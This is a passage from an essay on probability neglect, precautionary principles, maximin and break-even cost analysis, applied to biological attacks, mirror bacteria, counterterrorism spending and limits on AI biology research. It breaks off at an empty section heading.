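The best-known attempt is by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The participants then said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answers were:

| Outcome | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
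|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance was 99 times as large, people offered 18 times as much to avoid the penalty but only 1.43 times as much to avoid the shock. They offered $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance of a shock and about $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance. If avoiding the 99 percent chance is worth $10, avoiding the 1 percent chance should be worth about 10 cents, so they offered roughly 70 times too much.

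Paying some of that $7 may have been sensible, though. In other experiments that Sunstein describes, people waited for a real shock, and their bodies reacted to its stated intensity but not to its probability. If a 1 percent chance makes the wait almost as unpleasant as a 99 percent chance, it is reasonable to pay almost as much to avoid the wait.

Sunstein then tried a more realistic risk. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Half of the groups read only that it was a risk of cancer, while the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, reported a second round at Harvard:

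| Harvard group | Average offer | Median offer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description, 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $100 | 20 |
| Plain description, 1 in a million | $59 | $25 | 19 |
| Vivid description, 1 in 100,000 | $250 | $100 | 13 |
| Vivid description, 1 in a million | $211 | $200 | 15 |

The average offer was about four times as high for the larger risk when the description was plain, but 1.2 times as high when it was vivid. With the vivid description, the median offer was lower for the larger risk. The Chicago results showed a weaker form of the same pattern, with ratios of 2.7 for the plain description and 1.8 for the vivid one, and the difference between those ratios was not statistically significant.

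These groups are very small, so a few generous students could have changed the averages a lot. The answer form also limited what students could report. They ticked one of seven amounts, the highest of which was "$800 or more", so there was no separate box for ten times $200. This would have hidden differences mostly in the vivid groups, whose offers were higher. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because the median offer for the larger vivid risk was $100.

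### Outrage

Anger may have a similar effect to fear. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, and two colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, for which people can blame someone, with reactions to radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. In the nuclear waste case, people responded the same way to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. According to Sunstein's account, outrage had practically as much effect on people's sense of threat and intention to act as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal risk levels, outrage still had nearly the same effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

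Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention another explanation. People may want compensation for having a risk imposed on them, and the insult can be about as great at 1 in a million as at 1 in 100,000. Responding to that insult rather than to the chance of cancer isn't necessarily a mistake.

Sandman's practical advice suggests that people can neglect either the probability of an outcome or its severity. *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004), a column on his website, calls an outcome's severity and its unlikelihood "psychological antagonists". People who are already angry or afraid focus on how bad the outcome is, and apathetic people focus on how unlikely it is. Those in between tend to raise whichever point they aren't hearing. When chemical companies assured their neighbors that a disaster was very unlikely, the neighbors worried about how many people it would kill. When the companies dwelt on the deaths,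 someone would ask whether such a disaster wasn't really unlikely.

This observation comes from consulting experience rather than from controlled experiments, but it is a useful warning against assuming that frightening scenarios always lead to too much action. In the 2002 smallpox vaccination program, for example, health officials told hospital workers about the vaccine's rare but awful side effects and said much less about what a smallpox attack would do to unvaccinated staff. Few workers volunteered. According to the column, that imbalance was part of the reason.

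### Better experiments and a failed replication

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, improved on the earlier method by comparing each person's emotional choices with their choices about money. Students first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a certain side effect. They then chose one drug from each pair of drugs and one lottery from each matching pair of money lotteries.

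Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15 percent chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10 percent chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for A and 2.50 for B, so B is better. Someone following the maximin rule, which compares only the worst outcomes, would choose A because fever is less bad than insomnia. In the matching money lotteries, the student chooses between a 15 percent chance of losing 20 francs and a 10 percent chance of losing 25.

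In the first study, with 40 students, the worst-outcome rule best described 45 percent of them when they chose between drugs but only 5 percent when they chose between money lotteries. In a later study with 96 students, the figures were 76 percent for drugs and 21 percent for money. The later study also hid the probabilities and outcomes behind boxes on a screen. When choosing between money lotteries, students opened the probability boxes about as often as the outcome boxes. When choosing between drugs, they opened the probability boxes 4.0 times per choice and the outcome boxes 4.5 times. They therefore still looked at the probabilities of the drugs' outcomes, even if many of them then made little use of them.

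Pachur and colleagues found that a model in which people use probabilities but distort them explained the drug choices about as well as the worst-outcome rule did, so the results don't prove that students ignored the probabilities. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues found the same gap between drug choices and money choices among 153 students. Telling some of them to choose as fast as possible didn't widen the gap, which suggests that it isn't caused by emotion using up people's capacity to think.

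Another part of Rottenstreich and Hsee's work did not replicate in a larger study. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss. When people had only a 1 percent chance of getting whichever prize they chose, 70 percent chose the kiss, as if the low probability mattered less for the more exciting prize. A 2018 project repeated this with 7,218 people, and 51 percent chose the kiss when the prize was certain, compared with 47 percent when it was unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with a very small effect in the opposite direction.

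The atlas lists no replication of the shock experiment. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports a similar experiment, in which people demanded the same payment to accept a 1 percent chance of a shock as to accept a certain one. But the original theory covered both pleasant and painful outcomes, so the failure to replicate the kiss result should lower confidence in the theory. The drug experiments are now the better evidence for probability neglect, although they too were hypothetical and involved mostly young students.

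### Autumn 2001

People's behavior after September 11 is a more realistic test, but it is harder to interpret. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 350 more people died on American roads in the last three months of 2001 because travelers drove instead of flying. He later estimated about 1,500 such deaths in the twelve months after the attacks. Su and colleagues disputed this explanation in 2009. They found that road deaths had risen in the Northeast, near the attacks, without an unexpected increase in driving there, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

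Even if Gigerenzer is right, the deaths don't show which mistake the travelers made. In October 2001 nobody knew whether more hijackings were coming. Some travelers may have greatly overestimated the chance of one, while others may have known it was small and avoided flying anyway.

Fear of biological attack began before anyone knew about the anthrax letters. On October 2, two days before officials announced the first case, The New York Times reported that people were buying gas masks and filling prescriptions for Cipro, an antibiotic that most experts considered an unnecessary defense against anthrax. Zeckhauser and Sunstein list anthrax among the risks that the public overreacted to because people neglected probability. The purchases alone can't establish that the buyers neglected probability, because nobody had told them how likely an attack was.

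Some of the fear came from not knowing the facts. Fischhoff, in *Assessing and Communicating the Risks of Terrorism*, describes how a county health department in Pennsylvania dealt with a flood of calls about anthrax. Many people hadn't realized that they had to be exposed to anthrax to be at risk. Fischhoff responded with a simple diagram of the steps to harm: exposure, a dose high enough to cause illness, and a missed diagnosis or failed treatment.

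In mid-November 2001 he and his colleagues also ran an experiment with 973 Americans. They made some participants angry with a picture of people supporting Osama bin Laden, and others afraid with a picture of postal clerks sorting mail in gloves. The angry group gave lower probabilities for eight risky events than the frightened group did. This shows that emotions can change people's probability estimates, which is different from making them ignore probability. Terrorism makes many people angry, so it doesn't push everyone toward overestimating the danger.

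### Does dread track something real?

Slovic and others reply that ordinary people aren't making a mistake. Experts count deaths, while the public also cares about whether victims chose the risk, whether they could control it, and who bears it. A biological attack would do harm that a death count leaves out. It could empty schools and hospitals and make people afraid of one another. Malice matters too, because an attacker who succeeds once may try again.

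Sunstein accepts that such concerns are often legitimate, but he thinks probability neglect is "a large part of the reason" that the public fears terrorism more than experts do. The arsenic results are one way to test this. If people thought a gruesome cancer was three times as bad as an ordinary one, they should offer three times as much to avoid it at either probability. At Harvard, the vivid description multiplied the average offer by 3.6 when the risk was 1 in a million and by 1.04 when it was 1 in 100,000. In Chicago the figures were 1.9 and 1.2. This looks more like neglect than a consistent judgment of how much worse the gruesome cancer is, though the limit on the answer form may explain some of the pattern and the samples are too small to be conclusive.

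Stern and Wiener's catastrophe premium would give extra weight to deaths in a large biological attack, but the expected loss would still fall tenfold if the probability did. Social disruption and malice can therefore justify spending more at any given probability, but not spending the same amount regardless of the probability.

Fear of an attack is a real harm even if the attack never happens, and it can last for years. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that governments should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs. This could justify a visible but otherwise useless precaution, as long as it calms people. But a planner who adopts one for that reason should measure fear and consider whether telling people the truth about the risk would work as well.

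### From frightened students to expert warnings

The experiments don't show that people who warn of biological catastrophe, including those who now worry about AI, neglect probability. The participants were mostly students and other members of the public, and they usually answered questions about imaginary risks to themselves. None of the experiments asked about an engineered pathogen or an AI system. Someone who writes a warning for a government has more time and information, and is deciding how to protect other people.

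Experts may well share the bias to some degree. Fischhoff points out that they have emotions too, and many senior officials took Cipro in October 2001 in case they had been infected. Sunstein, however, thinks experts pay closer attention to probability because they are mainly concerned with the number of lives at stake.

Researchers could test experts directly by giving biosecurity specialists the same description of an attack and asking how much to spend on preventing it. They would tell half the specialists that the attack's annual chance is 1 in 100 and the other half that it is 1 in 1,000. If both groups recommended similar budgets, that would be much better evidence about expert warnings than law students' answers about how much they would pay for cleaner water.

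Even evidence of bias wouldn't refute a warning. According to *Perceptions of the Terrorist Threat and the Anthrax Attacks*, a post on a legal blog, Cheney had perhaps the most important personal reaction to the anthrax letters and stated the one percent doctrine only weeks later. Even if fear led him to the doctrine, it would have the same faults coming from a calm official. Likewise, the invented city's $20 million program is worth its cost at a 1 in 10,000 chance of a release, even if a terrified official recommends it.

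Critics of the warnings also have biases. In one study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90 percent said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. They apparently treated 1 in 4 million as zero, but over 40,000 trips the risk adds up to about 1 in 100. Someone who dismisses a small annual chance of a biological attack may be making the same mistake.

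## Precautionary principles and the maximin rule

Planners who don't trust any probability estimate may want a decision rule that doesn't need one. Under the precautionary principle, used in environmental policy, people guard against serious harm before scientists have proved that it will happen. Under maximin, a rule from decision theory, they compare options only by their worst outcomes. Both are more careful than the bare argument from possibility because their defenders usually try to specify when the rules apply.

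### Weak and strong precaution

Under weak versions of the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction. For example, the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

Strong precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a suspect activity, and they may not go ahead until they have shown that it is safe. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend this version for threats to the whole public and want scientific near-certainty of safety.

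Under weak precaution, an official in the invented city could not reject the $20 million program merely because nobody had proved that a release was coming. But the official would still have to judge whether the program was cost-effective, which depends on how likely a release is. Weak precaution is therefore compatible with reasoning from expected loss, and it resembles the evidence reading of Cheney's remark.

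Strong precaution is much less sensitive to probability. Suppose "near-certainty" means 99.9 percent. A company would have to withhold an AI model for designing viruses whether the chance of disaster was 5 percent or 0.5 percent. It could release the model only if the chance was below 0.1 percent, so the rule has a cutoff like the one in the one percent doctrine.

### How maximin works

Write v(a, s) for the value of option a if the world turns out to be in state s. For each option, find the lowest value it could have in any state. Then choose the option whose lowest value is highest:

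choose the a that maximizes min over s of v(a, s)

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the rule in a 2006 essay that Sunstein discusses at length:

| Option | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | You receive $100 | Someone shoots you |
| B | You receive $50 | You get a slap on the wrist |

B is the better choice under maximin because its worst outcome, a slap, is less bad than A's worst outcome, a gunshot.

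Most people would agree, but maximin would pick B even if A paid $100 million, because the rule doesn't take the money into account. It doesn't use the odds either, so it fails the probability test by design. Sunstein points out that A might be the better choice if it was almost certain to pay $100 and B was almost certain to end in the slap. Someone who valued small risks of death at the city's rate of $10 million per death would take A for the extra $50 if the chance of a gunshot was below about 1 in 200,000.

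### Rawls's three conditions

B seems obviously right because nobody has given any odds, $50 is a small sum, and a gunshot is terrible. The political philosopher John Rawls had listed these features in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used maximin to work out which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He thought the rule was plausible under three conditions:

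1. No reliable probabilities. The chooser can't say how likely the outcomes are, or is extremely unsure.
2. Little to gain. The chooser cares very little about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. Unacceptable outcomes. The rejected options could turn out in ways that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought it worked best when all three conditions held to the highest degree. Gardiner's Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle recommends precautions against the worst case when those conditions hold, and he thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met them. Sunstein answers that the crop example now looks badly out of date. He adds that a maximin climate policy would raise energy prices and probably unemployment and poverty, so it is implausible that people care little about what they would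 give up. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single rule can capture precaution.

Economists have long objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between two options. The first has a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin picks the second because its worst outcome is slightly less bad, which seems absurd, though Rawls meant the rule for cases where the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein concedes that the objection can work when people know that a probability lies within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 percent. The objection would therefore apply to anyone who used maximin for a biological attack after experts had agreed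 that its chance was tiny.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case: ambiguity aversion, which means deciding pessimistically because no precise probabilities are available, and risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Rawls's conditions mostly reflect ambiguity aversion, so the case for maximin should weaken as researchers learn more about a threat. A warning based on risk avoidance could still hold, but whoever gives it should say how much extra weight they give the worst outcomes.

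### Does "realistic" mean "likely enough"?

Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be "realistic", and most philosophers who defend precaution accept some such threshold. His own example needs one, because a slap on the wrist could conceivably break the skin and cause a fatal infection. If that possibility counts, both options could end in death, and maximin can no longer pick B on the grounds that a slap is harmless. The example works because readers dismiss the fatal infection as too unlikely to matter.

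Sunstein notes in a footnote that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must have at least some idea of its probability. So a rule meant for use when probabilities are unknown still requires an initial judgment about probability.

Gardiner's defenders could reply that an outcome is "realistic" when there is evidence for a mechanism that could produce it. A biologist can explain step by step how a pathogen might escape a vaccine, but nobody can explain how one would infect only left-handed people. This distinction is useful, but a plausible mechanism shows only that an outcome is feasible. Feasible outcomes can be extremely unlikely, so some rough judgment about likelihood is still necessary.

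Gardiner's principle can still be used, because someone can be confident that a threat's probability is above 1 in a billion without knowing whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. But anyone who relies on the principle should say roughly where the threshold lies, since a threat that became ten times less likely could fall below it.

### Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposed a rule for catastrophes only, arguing that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay a precaution without good reason when it costs money now but its benefits lie in the distant future. And some dangers involve Knightian uncertainty, so nobody can calculate their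 expected loss.

The arguments from public misjudgment and political delay are both compatible with expected loss. They justify correcting for predictable mistakes in weighing a small chance of an enormous harm, and the right correction would still shrink if the chance did. Only the appeal to uncertainty leaves probability out. The applications included terrorism, although the same writer thinks that terrorism makes people overreact. The two views are compatible because people can panic about a vivid threat one year and ignore it the next.

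In his 2024 article, Sunstein is more cautious about maximin itself. He begins with the objection that the rule is trivial when all of Rawls's conditions hold. If removing an unknown risk of catastrophe costs $1, people should obviously pay it. Real precautions usually cost more, and he has three main worries about following maximin when they do.

The first is high cost. Suppose a society faces 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, along with others that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of which have a 90 percent chance of happening. Maximin requires it to spend heavily on every potential catastrophe. Eliminating even one might use up the money it needs for the hazards that are almost certain to happen.

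His second worry is the loss of large benefits. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin requires a ban, because a ban avoids the possible $10 million loss. But a ban would have the higher expected value only if the chance of the loss was above 99.5 percent.

Precautions can also create uncertain risks of their own, and then the planner no longer has a safe option to choose.

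Sunstein's remedy is to ask how much worse the worst case is and how much the planner would give up to avoid it. He compares an option that could yield 10 or −5 with one that could yield 15 or −6. If equal differences between these numbers represent equal differences in value, choosing by maximin gives up 5 in the good case to save 1 in the bad case. If the same event decides whether either option turns out badly, that trade is worthwhile only when the event's probability is above five in six. Sunstein presents this kind of comparison as rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, but it is an incomplete break-even calculation, and the planner still needs some reason to think the true probability is above or below the threshold.

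### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues apply strong precaution to any threat of worldwide harm, even when its probability is known to be small. Their concern is ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing all his money or a species going extinct.

One of their two arguments is that a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but ruin becomes almost certain with enough exposures. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

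This argument uses the same arithmetic as "not if but when" and has the same limit. It is a good argument against a policy of taking such risks repeatedly, but a single exposure still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin. Whether a series of exposures is intolerable depends on how long it will last and how large each chance is.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because the harm lasts forever. The expected harm is then infinite at any probability above zero, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. This makes a 1 in 10 chance of ruin no worse than a 1 in 10 billion chance, and planners cannot use the argument to choose between two options that both carry some chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis by treating some natural risks as having practically zero probability, since life has survived them for billions of years. This is sensible, but it brings back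 a probability threshold, as does Gardiner's "realistic" requirement.

One of their points, that doubts about a reassuring model should make people more careful, holds up better. Suppose a planner thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, far closer to the higher figure. Calculating expected loss therefore leads to the same conclusion without assuming infinite harm.

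Taleb and colleagues apply strong precaution only to harm that can spread through the whole system. They leave out small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents they consider local and well studied, and include genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. Most warnings of bioterrorism concern attacks that would fall outside their rule. An anthrax release that killed 100,000 people would be horrific, but the disease doesn't normally pass from person to person, and humanity would recover. Only a threat that could multiply around the world and cause irreversible global harm comes close to what they mean by ruin.

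### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are perhaps the best biological candidate. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but living things overwhelmingly use one form of each. Their DNA is right-handed, for example, and the amino acids in their proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a synthetic organism with all of these molecules reversed.

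In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria. According to Stanford University (2024), where four of them worked, the group warned of untreatable infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems. Two members explained the reasoning in *Think Global Health*. Immune systems recognize molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect or clear mirror bacteria. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and keep causing infections. The group thought someone could build them within 10 to 30 years.

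Some of the researchers had worked toward mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for a project to build and safely deploy mirror cells, according to Tom Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026). After the warning, several American funders ruled out funding such work. A UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium, but major scientific bodies had not imposed one by February 2026. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

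Mirror bacteria largely meet the condition that no reliable probabilities are available. None exists to study, and nobody should create one to assess the risk. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' proceedings of a September 2025 workshop, reports one participant's view that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking.

The little-to-gain condition also mostly holds, because the most useful part of the field doesn't require living mirror cells. Mirror proteins may make longer-lasting drugs, and chemists can produce them without creating a living organism. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Sebastian Oehm calls mirror bacteria "not very useful, but very dangerous". Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so he has an interest in keeping the molecules legal. But the distinction between mirror molecules and mirror bacteria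 is sound, because the molecules can't reproduce and spread through an ecosystem.

Giving up mirror cells would still mean losing possible benefits. The cells might make mirror drugs more cheaply, and Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, recall earlier hopes for an industrial biology immune to ordinary infections. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, argues that people should weigh such benefits as well as the risks.

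The most disputed question is whether the worst outcome is realistic. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, because these drugs don't depend on handedness. The computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest otherwise. Ireland describes the evidence on immunity as less certain. These doubts lower the probability of catastrophe but don't make it negligible.

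If so, the case for restraint probably doesn't need maximin. Suppose that giving up mirror cells would cost the world $10 billion, and that a mirror catastrophe would kill 100 million people. At $10 million per death, restraint would be worth its cost if creating the bacteria had even a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to that catastrophe. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 could lower that estimate tenfold and still reach the same conclusion.

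After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This rule is a form of strong precaution, but it sets a standard that evidence could conceivably meet, unlike a demand to prove catastrophe impossible. *Microbial Primer* suggests gathering some of that evidence safely by testing how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients. If they grow poorly, mirror bacteria may struggle to live on natural ones.

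It is harder to decide how far before the final step research should stop. Ribosomes build proteins in cells, and a mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Oehm wants research to stop well short of a mirror bacterium, because once someone has almost built one, a small violation would be enough to finish it. Lean and colleagues observe that such restrictions on enabling research go beyond ordinary precaution. Stopping research earlier also blocks more useful work, which weakens the claim that there is little to gain from it.

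### Refusing a narrow set of questions

Suppose an AI company programs its model to refuse a short list of questions about making pathogens more dangerous. Most users would never ask them, so the company gives up little, though some vaccine researchers might need the answers. If the model also refuses ordinary biology questions, the loss could be large.

The probabilities are uncertain but not completely unknown. Trials such as the one with 153 novices give some evidence about how much a model helps, even if that evidence quickly goes out of date. The worst outcome of answering is that a user carries out a mass-casualty attack, which is unacceptable.

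Maximin doesn't necessarily favor refusing a request that could help someone carry out a biological attack. If the model refuses, an attacker could use another company's model or a textbook, so a mass-casualty attack is the worst outcome whether the model refuses or helps. If the attack would kill as many people either way, maximin ranks the two options equally. The obvious reason to refuse is that it makes an attack less likely, but maximin doesn't take likelihood into account.

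The same gap affects many biosecurity measures. Maximin favors a vaccine stockpile that halves the deaths in the worst attack, because the stockpile improves the worst outcome. It assigns no value to a police unit that halves the chance of the same attack, because the worst outcome doesn't change. A decision not to build mirror bacteria avoids this problem only if everyone refrains from building them. A single funder's refusal to support the work makes a catastrophe less likely, but doesn't rule it out while another laboratory remains free to build the bacteria.

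A company can better defend its refusals by arguing that they do little harm and probably make an attack less likely. It doesn't need to know precisely how much less likely, but it does need evidence that its model would help attackers more than the alternatives would.

### Halting biological AI research

A complete halt to AI research in biology would be much harder to justify, because nobody can seriously claim to care little about the benefits that would be lost. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In biology, these could include new drugs, faster vaccine development and earlier detection of outbreaks.

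Nor does a halt guarantee an acceptable minimum. Rawls's chooser gives up the chance of more in exchange for something he can be sure of, as Gardiner's chooser does by accepting the slap. A world without biological AI would still have natural pandemics, and terrorists could still try older methods. The three measures compare as follows:

| Measure | No reliable probabilities? | Little to gain by going without it? | Unacceptable outcome without it? | Acceptable worst outcome with it? |
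|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody creates mirror bacteria | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, if the warning is right | Yes, for this threat, if everyone complies |
| An AI model refuses a narrow set of questions | Partly | Yes, if the set stays narrow | Yes | No |
| All biological AI research stops | Partly | No | Yes | No |

### When both options could end in catastrophe

If research continues, someone might use AI to make a pathogen that kills millions, but stopping it would mean forgoing vaccines and detection tools, and a pandemic might then kill millions whom an AI-designed vaccine would have saved. If a planner classes both outcomes simply as "catastrophe", the maximin rule ranks the two options equally.

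Counting deaths breaks the tie arbitrarily, because the result depends on which scenarios people have imagined. Suppose the worst pandemic anyone has described with research continuing would kill 300 million people, and the worst one without it would kill 400 million. Under maximin, research should continue. If someone then describes an engineered pathogen that would kill 500 million, research should stop under the same rule, even though nobody has learned anything about how likely either disaster is. Treating extinction as an infinite harm doesn't break the tie either, because if each pandemic has some chance of ending humanity, both options have an infinite expected loss.

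A strong precautionary principle has the same problem. Neither the company that wants to continue its research nor the government that wants to stop it can show with near-certainty that its preferred choice is safe. Putting the burden of proof on the company decides the dispute in the government's favor, but it doesn't establish which choice would save more lives.

Gardiner could fairly reply that his principle was never meant for such a case, because people care a great deal about the gains they would give up. That reply avoids the absurd result, but it also means the principle can't guide the planner, who has to go back to comparing probabilities, however rough.

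A planner can also look for options between a complete halt and no limits. A government could restrict models that design whole viruses while funding those that detect outbreaks. But the dangerous and useful models may be hard to separate, since a model that predicts how a virus escapes immunity could help a vaccine designer as well as an attacker. Oehm thinks the mirror-life debate is easier than debates over other technologies because the useful molecules are distinct from the dangerous organisms.

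## Expected value when probabilities are tiny or unknown

A planner can use expected loss even when probabilities are very small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cite an expert estimate that a large asteroid has about a 1 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in any year. An impact could kill more than a billion people. If it killed exactly a billion, the expected loss would be one death a year. At the invented city's limit of $10 million per death, a system that removed the danger would be worth up to $10 million a year. If the chance were ten times smaller, the system would be worth only up to $1 million a year. At the cited estimate, an argument for a system costing $5 million a year passes the probability test, even though the outcome is horrific and almost certainly won't happen in anyone's lifetime.

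### Break-even analysis

For most threats nobody has an estimate as definite as the one for asteroids. Planners can still use break-even analysis, as in the earlier example of the city's program:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ harm it would prevent in an attack

Bozzette and colleagues (2003), in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, applied this method to the choice that faced the US government before the Iraq war, counting deaths on both sides instead of dollars. They used data from European and North American outbreaks since World War II to simulate five kinds of release. If officials isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts, the expected deaths were:

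| Scenario | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Release from a laboratory | 7 |
| Infected people spreading the virus | 19 |
| Attack on a building | 300 |
| Low-impact airport attack | 2,735 |
| High-impact airport attack | 54,728 |

Vaccinating health care workers in advance would cause about 25 deaths. It would prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of a building attack was above 22 percent, or if the chance of a high-impact airport attack was above 0.2 percent. Dividing 25 by each threshold shows that the vaccinations would save about 114 lives in the building attack and 12,500 in the airport attack.

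Officials could therefore disagree widely about how likely an attack was and still agree on what to do. An official who put the chance of the airport attack at 1 percent had reason to vaccinate the workers, and so did one who put it at 20 percent. At 0.1 percent, the risk of that attack alone no longer justified the program.

But each threshold covers only one kind of attack. Suppose an official estimated a 10 percent chance of a building attack and a 0.15 percent chance of a high-impact airport attack. Both probabilities are below their thresholds, but given the two risks together, the vaccinations would be expected to save about 30 lives and cause 25 deaths.

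Vaccinating the public as well would cause 482 deaths. Even if that prevented all 54,728 deaths in the worst scenario, the chance of the attack would have to be at least 0.9 percent for the expected number of lives saved to match the number lost. The real threshold is higher, because some people would die anyway and vaccinating the workers alone would save many. Bozzette and colleagues favored vaccinating the public only if a national attack or multiple attacks were likely.

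The calculation is different for individuals deciding whether to be vaccinated. According to the CDC's *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), even with a 1 in 10 chance of an attack causing 1,000 initial cases, an ordinary American was more likely to have a serious reaction to the vaccine than to catch smallpox.

### How many attacks would justify the spending?

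The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied break-even analysis to American counterterrorism as a whole. They multiplied the probability of an attack by its losses and by the share of the risk that the spending removes, then calculated how many attacks would make the result equal the cost. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, they calculated that annual domestic spending was about $25 billion before September 11 and rose by about $75 billion over the following decade. They concluded in *Terror, Security, and Money* that, to break even, the increase would have had to prevent up to 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day.

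That number depends heavily on the choice of attack. It is based on a loss of $100 million per attack and spending that removes 45 percent of the risk. A biological attack that killed 100,000 people would cause a loss of $1 trillion, at $10 million per death, and the spending would break even if such attacks would otherwise happen once every six years. For an attack that killed a million people, it would break even at once every sixty years. No such attack has happened since 1970, which makes the six-year figure hard to believe but doesn't rule out the sixty-year one.

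A similar calculation in the Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) values each life saved at $15 million. By that measure, the $72 billion that the government spent in 2016 would have to prevent some 4,800 deaths a year to be justified, while Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since September 11. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those deaths happened with the security measures in place, and a few quiet years are little evidence about rare, enormous attacks. Preventing one attack with 100,000 deaths every twenty years or so would justify the spending, but anyone who defends it on those grounds has to show that it does this.

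Mueller and Stewart also accuse officials of adding probabilities that they should multiply, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011). If terrorists have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a target and an even chance of succeeding there, multiplying gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of a successful attack, while adding gives just over 1 in 2.

### When the stakes settle the answer

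The break-even probability falls as the stakes rise. Suppose the city's $20 million program would prevent half the deaths in an attack of any size:

| Deaths without the program | Break-even annual probability |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 8 billion, roughly everyone alive | 1 in 2 billion |
| 100 trillion, counting future people | 1 in 25 trillion |

An expert might be able to argue that the chance of a large attack is below 1 in 25,000, but nobody can show that the chance of human extinction is below 1 in 25 trillion. Even cutting any realistic estimate a thousandfold wouldn't bring it near that threshold. The argument uses expected loss throughout, but in practice it fails the probability test, and a planner who follows it will fund the same program as one who looks only at the worst case.

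Expected loss still helps a planner choose between programs. If one program halves the chance of extinction and another cuts it by a tenth at the same cost, the planner should buy the first. Maximin ranks the two equally, because extinction remains possible under both.

### Three estimates of extinction risk

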